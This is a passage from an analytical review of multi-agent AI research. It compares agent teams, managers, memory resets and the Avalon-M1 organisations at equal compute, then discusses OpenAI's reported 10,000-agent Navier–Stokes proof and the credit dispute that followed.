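Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, observed the same kind of exchange when they gave agents a shared folder of scored attempts, notes and tools. On an exercise published by Anthropic, in which agents speed up a program for a simulated processor, a team of four agents cut the running time to 1,103 cycles, compared with 1,350 for a single agent. The team made 596 evaluations and the single agent 56, so this comparison mixes the effect of sharing with that of extra work. But the team also beat the best of four agents working separately on this task and two others.

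Just over a third of the team's attempts started from another agent's program. These attempts improved the result 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and they produced two thirds of the new records. But agents choose which programs to build on, so part of the difference may be because they picked the most promising ones.

### How copying spreads

Wang and colleagues examined 166,831 forum posts by teams of two to 32 Qwen agents. Most posts reported what an agent had tried and the score it got, often with a tag such as WIN or FAIL. The agents were asked at the start to share clear successes and failures, but they developed other habits on their own. On Borden Source Inversion, where each agent could submit only once every two minutes, most teams began to announce experiments before running them. Once one agent did so, 88% of its teammates followed.

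The announcements did not always prevent duplicate work. In the two runs where the researchers could match announcements to submissions, about a third named settings that a teammate had tried minutes earlier.

Agents quickly copied good results. In one team of nine, after one agent found a new best solution, six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Agents also agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. In Park and colleagues' terms, a team like this has many members but few independent groups.

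According to Wang and colleagues, this copying helps a small team but makes a large one converge on a single solution, much as the agents did in the fully connected network that Lazer and Friedman simulated. But Wang and colleagues analysed posts only from teams of at most 32, so they infer this convergence from the large teams' scores. A team of 100 might also do badly because its members miss useful posts among thousands of others. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check how similar the members' solutions become as a team grows.

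Different instructions might also keep a large team's approaches more varied. Park and colleagues told every agent to start with an approach that no other agent had claimed. An agent could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and then had to keep some variation of its own. Wang and colleagues' forum note contained no such rules. Park and colleagues tried their rules only on teams of up to five, so it is unclear how well the rules would work with 100 agents.

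### Adding a manager

A company would not normally let 100 employees organise themselves through one message board, so Wang and colleagues tried giving a team of ten agents a manager. One agent assigned work to the other nine and read their reports, and the workers could not communicate with one another.

On all three tasks in the comparison, managed teams did worse than both individuals and teams without a manager at every budget. On Borden Source Inversion, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while an average team without a manager scored 76.5. Workers in managed teams had to wait for assignments, and they learned of a colleague's discovery only if the manager passed it on.

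This does not show that all management is harmful. The researchers added a manager and removed the forum at the same time, so some of the loss may come from cutting off contact between the workers. They also used the ordinary model as the manager, without training it to delegate.

Agents rarely became leaders without being appointed. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of the 707 Qwen forum runs. In one of these, an agent in a team of five took charge minutes after a teammate's breakthrough. It divided up the search, settled a disagreement with a single test and gave each teammate a place in a queue of experiments. It also told one teammate to stop submitting, so that teammate mostly waited for about 50 minutes. The team finished fourth out of ten teams of its size.

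### When the search slows down

Giving each agent more time is another way to use a larger budget, but it may add very little. On Graph Node Classification, Wang and colleagues' single agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two communicating agents reached 57.4 in six hours, the same number of agent-hours as one agent working for 12. The better of two agents working separately scored 57.6, so in such a small team the benefit came from the second attempt rather than from communication.

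*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents slow down because they carry too much of their own history. A long record of earlier attempts keeps them working on the same solution and making smaller and smaller changes. On one programming contest problem, the typical edit by a team of four shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and the team's reasoning before each proposal fell to about a quarter of its original length.

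To remedy this, Tan and colleagues save the best solution, delete everything else and start new agents from it. To test the method, they took runs that had stopped improving on the contest problem and gave each agent 30 more proposals. Some agents continued with their full history and others started afresh.

| Agents | Further gain with history | Further gain after forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6%, for $6.66 | 4.5%, for $3.44 |
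| Four separate agents | 1.9%, for $27.51 | 7.0%, for $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4%, for $24.67 | 9.2%, for $15.32 |

Forgetting took less compute because the new agents did not have to process a long history with every step. The team had the largest gain, but its advantage over separate agents is uncertain because the gain varied a lot across its three runs (standard deviation 6.9 percentage points).

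On four tasks, teams that forgot three times did 10% better on average than separate agents for the same money. The separate agents kept their histories, so the figure combines the benefits of teamwork and forgetting. The gains from forgetting shrank with each reset. On the contest problem, the score rose by 11.2% after the first reset, 4.8% after the second and 1.7% after the third.

Deleting the history can make results worse if it contains useful lessons. When Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from writing notes and reusable tools, its result on the processor exercise worsened from 1,350 to 1,601 cycles. Their system keeps the notes and, after five evaluations without an improvement, prompts the agent to study the best attempts and try a fundamentally different approach.

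Another option is to regroup the agents. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system that normally has nine agents, three to analyse results and six to run experiments. The agents discuss possible directions, criticise one another's proposals and divide into small teams. If a team's recent experiments bring no improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and may form new teams. All the agents can read the record of failures.

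On a task that involved training a small language model, this system needed 34 experiments to reach a result that a single agent reached in 65. Counting experiments leaves out the computation used for discussion, but it is a sensible measure when each experiment takes much more computation than the discussion around it. In another test, which began with a solution the system had already found, the group made seven more accepted improvements while the single agent made none in 100 experiments, so restarting from a good solution is not always enough to produce further improvements.

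A team may keep making progress for longer when a task has many separate answers. Anthropic had coordinated agents look for security vulnerabilities and review one another's findings, while another agent decided which findings were valid and new. The team kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate throughout a long run. The independent agents in the comparison had a smaller area to search, so their lower total does not show that they were less efficient. Park and colleagues note that the two groups used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability within the area they both searched.

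## Agent organisations compared at equal compute

A team of agents usually uses more computation than one agent, so a higher score does not show that teamwork helped. A single agent with the same amount of computation might have done just as well. *Avalon-M1* describes a model that its developers trained specifically to work in organisations, and also tests that model without an organisation, using similar computation.

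### One reward for nine agents

The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, comes from the company General Reasoning and has 120 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models. An organisation consists of a chief agent, which the developers call the CEO, and up to eight specialists. All are copies of the same model.

The CEO reads the task, decides how many specialists to hire and writes a role for each, such as "Data Engineer" or "Quantitative Analyst". The agents share files, an archive for longer documents and a message board with topic channels. Each agent can receive a channel's posts in full, as snippets or not at all. It can also look up everything a teammate has read and written. Messages arrive only at an agent's next turn, so they never interrupt its work.

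The developers started from a base model by NVIDIA and fine-tuned it on 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. Then came 200 steps of reinforcement learning, which worked roughly as follows:

1. The training program picks tasks from 147 environments, such as rebuilding a piece of software or betting on sports. For each task it draws a limit on the number of specialists, from zero to eight.
2. The model attempts each task 16 times.
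3. Each attempt stops at a deadline, and the program adds up the rewards that all the agents have earned by then. The deadline rose from two hours to just over five during training.
4. The program compares each total with the totals of the other attempts at the same task.
5. It changes the weights so that everything the agents wrote in an above-average attempt becomes more likely, and everything they wrote in a below-average attempt becomes less likely.

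If one organisation passes 70% of a program's tests and the average is 50%, a specialist who spent two hours on a dead end gets the same reinforcement as the one who wrote the working code. The developers did not try to estimate each agent's contribution. They relied on useful habits appearing more often in successful attempts, a pattern that takes many attempts to detect. By the end, a training step used up to 900 groups of 16, and they thought even this was well below the critical batch size.

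The deadline gives parallel work its advantage, because without it an agent that needs ten hours would score as well as a team that needs two. The developers therefore favoured tasks with partial credit, so that an attempt cut short still had a meaningful score. They also penalised organisations that hired fewer specialists than the limit allowed, so the amount of hiring is not evidence that the specialists were useful.

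After training, the developers compared an organisation of eight specialists with a single agent on 16 benchmarks scored as percentages. The organisation did better on 12 of them, and its average lead across all 16 was 3.6 points.

### The same tokens without the organisation

Two controls show where this lead comes from. In one, a single agent had to write at least as many tokens as the eight-specialist organisation before submitting its answer. In the other, eight agents worked separately and another copy of the model read their attempts and chose one. The developers ran both controls on 14 of the benchmarks.

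| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation | One agent, longer thinking | Eight separate agents and a selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (facts that are hard to find) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
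| HealthBench (medical questions) | 49.4% | 50.5% | 56.4% | 48.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Average of all 14 | 52.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |

On the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent, longer thinking recovered about four fifths of the organisation's combined gain. This comparison favours the organisation because it excludes the three benchmarks where the organisation lost. Over all 14, the organisation gained 4.1 points over the single agent, longer thinking 3.7 and the separate agents 3.3. Most of the improvement in scores therefore came from the extra computation.

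The averages don't show the large differences between benchmarks. The organisation scored far higher than the separate agents on JobBench and DRACO-Internal, where someone has to divide the work or combine several findings, but far lower on BrowseComp-Internal. Ordinary repeated sampling suits BrowseComp-Internal because at least one of the eight searches often finds the fact, and the selector can recognise it.

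Neither control matches the organisation's compute exactly. Longer thinking matches only the tokens that the organisation's agents write, which leaves out the computation they use to read one another's messages. The separate agents match the organisation in number but may use a different number of tokens. A bigger problem is that Avalon-M1-Mini had little training in working alone. Only a fifth of its training attempts, and about a tenth of its training tokens, came from single agents. The developers could not afford to train a second model on single-agent work with the same computation, and such a model might have done better in both controls.

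### The same score sooner

The organisation's clearer advantage is in latency. The developers calculated a "derived latency" from the log of each run rather than timing the runs directly, because a request on their shared machines may have to queue behind others.

Every agent has its own clock in this calculation. The clock advances by one second for every 50 tokens the agent writes or 15,000 new tokens it reads, and by the measured running time of its tools. A specialist's clock starts at the CEO's time when the CEO hires it. If an agent receives a message sent at a later time than its clock shows, its clock jumps forward to that time. The task's latency is the latest clock time at the end.

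For example, a CEO might write 3,000 tokens of plans and hire two specialists, who write 15,000 and 9,000 tokens. The CEO then writes a 2,000-token report. If we ignore reading and tools, the steps on the longest chain take 60, 300 and 40 seconds, for a total of 400 seconds. A single agent would need 580 seconds to write the same 29,000 tokens. The longest chain here contains 69% of the tokens. In Avalon-M1-Mini's organisations, the share was usually between 26% and 50%.

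By this measure, longer thinking took about three times as long as the organisation, for example 132 minutes instead of 48 on an olympiad proof. The separate agents took about 1.8 times as long, because each had to do the whole task and the selector could not start until the slowest had finished. The organisation was slower than one ordinary agent on HealthBench, where a question takes less than three minutes and hiring takes up much of that time.

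The ratios are less certain than they look. The calculation assumes that nine agents can all run at full speed, so a laboratory with few chips would save less time. The actual writing speed on the developers' machines ranged from 37 to 74 tokens a second. The single agent in the longer-thinking control also had to continue until it reached its token count, even if it already had a good enough answer. The threefold difference is therefore between the times at which the two methods finished, and they may have reached their scores earlier. On Terminal-Bench, the organisation finished in 32 minutes and the separate agents in 106, but the organisation solved fewer tasks.

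EdgeBench avoids the problem of the forced finish because it records the best score so far during research and engineering tasks of up to 12 hours. The single agent led at first, while the organisations were hiring and planning. After about 0.4 hours, organisations with two or four specialists overtook it. They finished with scores of 19.2% and 19.8%, compared with 18.5% for the single agent and 18.1% for an organisation with eight specialists. The smaller organisations were ahead for most of the 12 hours, but their lead was too small to rely on.

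The developers also tested strict limits on research time, using DRACO-Internal and an earlier version of the model. Agents had 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to search and take notes, and the CEO could then write its report without a time limit. The organisation was behind at three minutes and ahead at the longer limits. This is good evidence that a team gathers material faster, though the comparison excludes writing time.

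### What coordination costs

Organisations with eight specialists often did worse than smaller ones. On olympiad proofs, the score rose from 23.8% with one agent to 45.2% with four specialists, then fell to 39.0% with eight. On SWE-Bench Pro, the score rose to 35.3% with two specialists and fell to 23.5% with eight. That set has only 51 tasks, so the eight-specialist organisation solved two fewer than the single agent. In a simulated season of sports betting, the single agent lost about 4% of its money and the eight-specialist organisation lost 23%.

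*Avalon-M1* models the cost with a count of contacts, as Brooks did for programmers. Suppose that each contact takes up a fraction *c* of an agent's time. If all *n* agents talk to each other, each has *n* − 1 contacts and spends this share of its time on coordination:

u_all = *c*(*n* − 1).

In a reporting tree there are only *n* − 1 links in total. Each link has two ends, so the average agent spends

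u_tree = 2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

If *c* is 5%, nine fully connected agents each spend 40% of their time on coordination, while nine agents in a tree spend an average of 9%. This average never exceeds 2*c*, however large the tree grows, though the agent at the top may have too many contacts.

In long training tasks, the measured coordination share rose from 12% when the CEO could hire one specialist to 30% when it could hire eight. The tree formula fits this curve well, while the fully connected formula fits worse than a horizontal line. But this result depends on counting use of the shared archive as coordination. The agents also did not really communicate in a tree. In larger teams, specialists spent about 12% of their time communicating with one another by the end of training and at most about 3% communicating with the CEO.

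To find out whether a team saves time, the developers extend Amdahl's law. Let *p* be the fraction of the work that can run in parallel, φ the share of time that agents spend on the task itself, and ρ the share of their parallel work that is useful rather than duplicated or in conflict. Let *d* be any coordination delay during which the task stands still, as a fraction of the time one agent would need. Then the team's time, again as a fraction of one agent's, is

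τ = (1 − *p*) + *p*/(*n*φρ) + *d*.

With nine agents and *p* = 0.9, Amdahl's law alone gives 0.2, a fivefold speedup. If the agents spend 70% of their time on the task, 80% of that work is useful and *d* is 0.1, the result is 0.38, a speedup of only 2.6. If *d* is as large as *p*, no number of agents can be faster than one.

More talk can help in this model, because it can raise ρ by preventing duplicate work. During training, organisations with two to four specialists scored highest when they spent 5–15% of their time on coordination, and those with five to eight scored highest at 15–20%. These are only correlations, and a hard problem may both lower the score and require more discussion.

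### Which tasks suit a team

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) introduced MacNet, a system that connects more than a thousand agents in a network. As the number of agents grew, performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Irregular networks did better than regular ones. Early work like this encouraged the hope that a simple curve would describe all large groups of agents.

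Later results have been less consistent. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) calls the evidence on scale mixed because extra model calls sometimes make results worse. Plotting performance against the number of agents also cannot separate the effect of organisation from that of computation unless the total compute budget stays fixed as agents are added.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models on six benchmarks. The newest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked as a single agent and in four types of team: independent agents, a manager with workers, peers who debate, and a hybrid with a manager and some contact between workers. All five arrangements had the same prompts, tools and total budget. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate for two of the team types.

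| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Manager with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (analyse companies) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (find information) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft (make objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

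Debating peers gained 9% on BrowseComp-Plus and 6% on Workbench, but lost 42% on PlanCraft. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%. The poor results for independent agents aren't evidence against repeated sampling, because the system only joined their answers, without a vote or a selector.

Records of individual runs help explain the extremes. In Finance-Agent, one worker can read the news about a merger while another studies company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, making a diorite wall takes three short steps: look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft the wall. A managed team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were redundant, and the messages about them used up the budget.

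Kim and colleagues try to predict such results from measurable features of the task. Using a team improved results less, or made them worse, when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Inefficiency also seemed to hurt teams more when a task involved many tools. Whether a task divides into separate parts appears to matter most, but the paper's benchmark complexity score does not capture this. Finance-Agent and PlanCraft have almost the same score (0.41 and 0.42) but opposite results.

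The statistical model is weak. It explains 37% of the variation in performance on held-out data, while a much simpler version with only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The full model picks the best structure for 87% of held-out cases, but these come from the same six benchmarks, and it predicts success rates poorly on a new benchmark.

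Even the 45% threshold is less certain than Kim and colleagues suggest. They call it their most robust finding because a single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor after they allow for having only six benchmarks. But this shows only that teams also do better on easier tasks. The estimated effect of extra agents helping less on easy tasks is not significant under the same check. The threshold fits 15 of 16 further combinations of model and benchmark, though each was tested on just 20 tasks. It is a reasonable rule of thumb for models like these.

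The teams also probably did not use the same amount of computation as the single agent. The single agent and the hybrid team had similar success rates, 46.6% and 45.2%, but the single agent had five times as many successes per token. They probably had the same compute limit but used different amounts. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, and their average result is worse than it looks. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes a stricter method for customer service, where the manager's planning also counts towards the team's budget and the conversation ends when the budget runs out.

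Budget size may explain why Kim and colleagues expect trouble beyond three or four agents, while Wang and colleagues found benefits from teams of ten. An average run in Kim's study used about 4,800 tokens. The number of turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, which would mean about seven turns for one agent and 157 for ten. Spreading 4,800 tokens over that many turns would leave hardly any for the task. Wang and colleagues gave every agent its own 12 hours, so the total budget grew with the team.

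### When a manager helps

In Wang and colleagues' tests, teams with an untrained manager did worse than teams without one. Yet Avalon-M1-Mini's organisations became more hierarchical as they improved. In software-building tasks, "Lead Engineers" rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Leads mostly built software, spending only 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for other specialists. The other specialists tested, reviewed and extended the leads' work. But the model learned many things at once, so this does not show that the hierarchy caused the improvement.

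In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had good results with a leader whose weights they did not train for the job. The leader gives each researcher agent a profile with its own approach, knowledge and skills, but every researcher works on the whole task. The leader passes on findings together with the conditions under which they held. It can send an unsolved problem to only one additional researcher, so that a single failure doesn't distract the whole team.

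In one study, teams of four agents wrote programs for graphics chips, using two OpenAI models. In the seven cases where all the teams produced a working program, sharing findings gave a faster program than separate work five times and a slower one twice, taking up to 31% longer to run. Sharing combined with specialised roles gave the fastest program all seven times, by 2% to 28% over separate work. Each result comes from a single run, and no comparison isolates the leader's contribution. The whole system also beat a single Codex agent, but each researcher in the system had as much time as that agent, so the comparison did not establish an advantage at equal compute.

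Training may be one reason managers help in some studies and hurt in others. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super has the same base model as Avalon-M1-Mini but was not trained to work in organisations. In the same kind of organisation, its average score fell by 2.7 points, while Avalon-M1-Mini's rose by 3.6. Some of this drop may come from unfamiliar tools, because Nemotron working alone also did better in a different environment. But managers can help without such training, since untrained managers raised scores by 81% on Finance-Agent. *Avalon-M1* also cites an Anthropic test in which 100 copies of Claude Opus 5.5, given only messaging tools, organised themselves into two tiers for a set of Lean proofs but kept a flat structure for another task.

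The type of task clearly matters, because the same managers improved performance on Finance-Agent and reduced it on PlanCraft. Task type explains less of why Wang's and Zhou's results for managed teams went in opposite directions, because both studies gave agents hours to improve a solution that a program could score.

The organisations also differed in what their workers could see. Wang's managed workers had no contact with one another, whereas Avalon-M1-Mini's specialists could read everything their teammates did and Zhou's researchers could look up the team's public records. Kim and colleagues come closest to testing this directly, because their hybrid team has a manager but also allows contact between workers. It did better than a managed team without that contact on PlanCraft (34.6% against 28.2%), worse on Finance-Agent (60.4% against 63.1%) and slightly worse overall. In short tasks,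 contact between workers may not be worth the compute it uses. Cutting workers off from one another is likely to do more harm in a 12-hour search, where sharing a single useful discovery can save hours of work.

Wang's workers also had to wait for assignments, whereas Zhou's kept working on the whole task and could ignore the leader's advice. It seems most likely that Wang's managers got poor results because their workers were both isolated and kept waiting. Researchers could test this by giving the managed team its forum back, and then letting the workers choose their own next step while the manager only advises.

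## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the motion of fluids. The group was a hundred times the size of Wang and colleagues' largest teams, which did worse than smaller ones. Nearly everything outsiders know about the run comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

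### A problem with four versions

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density with velocity *u* and pressure *p*, in units that make the viscosity 1, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* − Δ*u* + ∇*p* = *f*

∇·*u* = 0.

The first two terms give the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The third is the effect of viscosity, or internal friction, which evens out differences in speed. The fourth is the effect of pressure, and *f* is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation keeps the volume of every piece of fluid constant.

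Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a blowup, or singularity, in which the speed becomes infinite within a finite time. Real fluids cannot do this, so a blowup would mean the equations no longer described the fluid.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official statement has four versions. Versions A and B ask for a proof that smooth flows with no outside force stay smooth forever, either in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats itself (B). Versions C and D ask for a flow that breaks down in one of those settings, and they allow a smooth outside force. A proof of C that uses such a force therefore does not refute A. *AI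 Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) says that most people mean the versions without a force when they talk about the problem.

### The run

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they put the model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of different sizes, and agents could send messages only within their own group. Some groups received versions A and B and looked for a proof, while others received C and D and looked for a counterexample.

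The researchers also set easier problems, including one on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and found a blowup from a smooth start with no outside force. The proof is in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*.

This success surprised the researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave those agents the Euler solution. During the effort, they switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights for new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

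The agents finished their proof of C and D on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Work on Navier–Stokes accounted for 2.7 million of the 4.9 million messages sent across all problems, and about 130 billion of the roughly 300 billion tokens written, so more than half of the writing went into other problems. OpenAI's announcement contained solutions only to Navier–Stokes and Euler.

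These totals allow a few averages.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 10,000 × 88 | At most 880,000 |
| Messages per agent | 2.7 million / 10,000 | About 270 |
| Tokens written per agent | 130 billion / 10,000 | About 13 million |
| Tokens written per message | 130 billion / 2.7 million | About 48,000 |

The agent-hours are an upper limit because the 88 hours are counted from when the first agents started on any problem. Even if the Euler agents started immediately, only about 38 hours remained when they finished, and OpenAI then moved agents to Navier–Stokes. If the winning group reached its full size only after that move, it put in no more than about 380,000 agent-hours.

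The averages per agent are rough too. OpenAI gave the group's size as "on the order of" 10,000, which could mean 5,000 or 20,000. That is the number of agents running at the same time in one group, whereas the message and token totals seem to cover every group that worked on Navier–Stokes, so the winning group's true averages may be lower. Tokens per message is the only average that doesn't depend on the number of agents.

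That number suggests that the agents did most of their thinking alone. If a typical message was 500 tokens long, messages made up about 1% of what the agents wrote. Reading messages may have taken far more computation than writing them. An agent that read all 2.7 million messages would have processed about a hundred times as many tokens as the average agent wrote. Each agent probably read only a small fraction of them, but OpenAI did not explain how messages reached the agents.

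Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put the cost of the computation at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the share of those tokens used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI has not published what the internal model costs to run.

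### How the flow blows up

With an outside force, the hard part is finding a flow that blows up while the force stays smooth. A blowup alone is easy to arrange, because anyone can choose a flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the left side of the equation and call the result the force *f*. But that force usually becomes infinite too.

OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes longer and thinner. Two mathematicians at Fudan University describe it in more accessible terms in Lei and Ren (2026), *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, and its companion, *Part II* (2026). Let λ be the square root of the time left before the blowup. The core of the vortex is about λ wide and λ^(1−δ) long, and its speed is about λ^(−1−δ), where δ is a positive number below 1/200. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, which gives

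λ² × λ^(1−δ) × λ^(−2−2δ) = λ^(1−3δ).

As λ goes to 0, the speed becomes infinite, but the energy in the core goes to 0 because the core shrinks so quickly.

This vortex alone would still need an infinite force, so the proof adds pulses, which are rapid ripples in the velocity. A ripple of the form *a* cos θ averages to zero, but the momentum it carries depends on its square, which averages *a*²/2. With the right sizes and directions, the pulses carry just enough momentum to cancel the infinite part of the force. They leave smaller errors, and each round of corrections leaves still smaller ones. Repeating the corrections indefinitely leaves a force that fades faster than any power of λ and is smooth even at the moment of the blowup.

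Lei and Ren could divide the proof between two papers because the pulse construction needs only six listed properties of the vortex. Polymath8's groups worked in parallel and needed similarly little from one another. But the pulses can cancel forces only in certain directions, so whoever designs the vortex has to know that restriction first. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether its agents divided the work this way.

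### Did it take ten thousand agents?

OpenAI reported no smaller run on the same problem with the same model, prompts and time limit. It also did not report the sizes of the unsuccessful groups. A thousand agents might have found the proof, or a hundred separate groups of 100 might have found it sooner. Wang and colleagues' results would favour dividing the agents, but those results came from a much weaker model on different tasks.

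OpenAI also changed the model without announcing when it made the switch or how much better the new version was, so part of the success may come from better weights rather than more agents. During the run, people chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result was useful, moved agents and had Codex carry ideas between groups. Without this guidance, a group given only the problem statement might have found nothing in 88 hours.

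The run does put an upper limit on the proof's serial depth for this model, because all the steps that had to be done in sequence fit into 88 hours. Ten thousand agents working for that long put in 880,000 agent-hours, which would take 100 agents 8,800 hours, or about a year. If the proof required that much work and the work divided well, the larger group cut the time from about a year to about four days. If most of the agents repeated one another's attempts, a much smaller group could have finished almost as soon.

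Other results suggest that hard mathematics does not always need so many agents. Nearly 100 agents of the same kind solved the Euler problem in at most about 5,000 agent-hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira also describe a result that Anthropic reported in August on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line. An unreleased version of Claude proved that more than 66% of them do, up from a previous best of about 42%. It coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics, roughly one four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total. The problems differ too much for these numbers to show how many agents Navier–Stokes needed, but the smaller efforts make it hard to attribute the Navier–Stokes result to the number of agents alone.

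### Two people on a neighbouring problem

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related equations as a private collaboration for about a year, with help from Claude, Codex and other AI tools. They started from the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 the pair had constructed a blowup for a version of the Euler equations by combining infinitely many layers of flow. The force on each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not.

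In mid-August, Buckmaster and Alpöge found a way to make the force smooth for the Euler equations. They had a Lean-verified proof by 22 August and planned to spend longer on a readable version, but word of their progress leaked, so they published on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. According to Quanta, Buckmaster told readers that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop".

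Quanta reports that both efforts relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. The 88 hours therefore exclude years of human research that the agents did not have to repeat.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's proof leaves open whether this can happen. They did not release a file of numerical data needed to check one of the main steps, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. If the claim holds, two people with AI models will have settled a version of the problem that many mathematicians care about more. This would not show that small teams are better in general, because the two efforts used different models and different amounts of time and computation.

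Credit for the September results is in dispute. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed into a direction it learned about from the pair's work, and whether their private material in Codex had played a part. He also alleged that Bubeck wanted to remove Alpöge from authorship because Alpöge works for a competitor, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work but has apologised for one remark. TNW says in *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* that it did not independently verify either account of the private calls.

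OpenAI accepts that the rumour behind its effort concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, and it recognises their priority on the forced Euler equations. It maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. At first the company could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had improved its models. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts.

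The mathematics gives some independent evidence that OpenAI's agents did not copy Buckmaster and Alpöge's argument. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but OpenAI maintains that the proofs differ significantly, and Lei and Ren describe one clear difference. Buckmaster and Alpöge amplify finer and finer layers using the flow they have already built, while OpenAI's pulses supply momentum that a collapsing vortex lacks. The rumour was still useful to OpenAI, because it suggested that a problem of this kind could now be solved.

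### Where the proof stands

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* of 11 September 2026 said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the institute's evaluation process as "deliberately unhurried". The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026 still referred to "claims". Under its rules, the institute will consider a solution for the prize only after it has been in print for at least two years and has won general acceptance. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money.

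Other mathematicians have been similarly positive but careful. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official problem statement, told Quanta that he was "thrilled" and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone but says only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". It also describes the proof as joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

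Independent review of the 166-page proof was incomplete when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in late September. The first follow-up papers they found used the construction as stated without checking it. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) likewise takes properties of OpenAI's flow from the manuscript. It studies flows that share some of those properties but requires the force to be analytic, which is stricter than requiring it to be smooth.

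Lei and Ren's two papers are the closest thing to an outside check. Lei and Ren work through the whole construction and change parts of it. For example, they cancel the full leftover force at a step where OpenAI cancels only its leading part, and they recalculate the pressure less often. Because they could make these changes, they probably understood the proof. However, they wrote the papers as an explanation, claim no original contribution and do not give a referee's verdict. Part II appeared in November, so two experts took until then to finish a readable account of a proof that the agents had found in less than four days.

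### What a formal proof leaves to people

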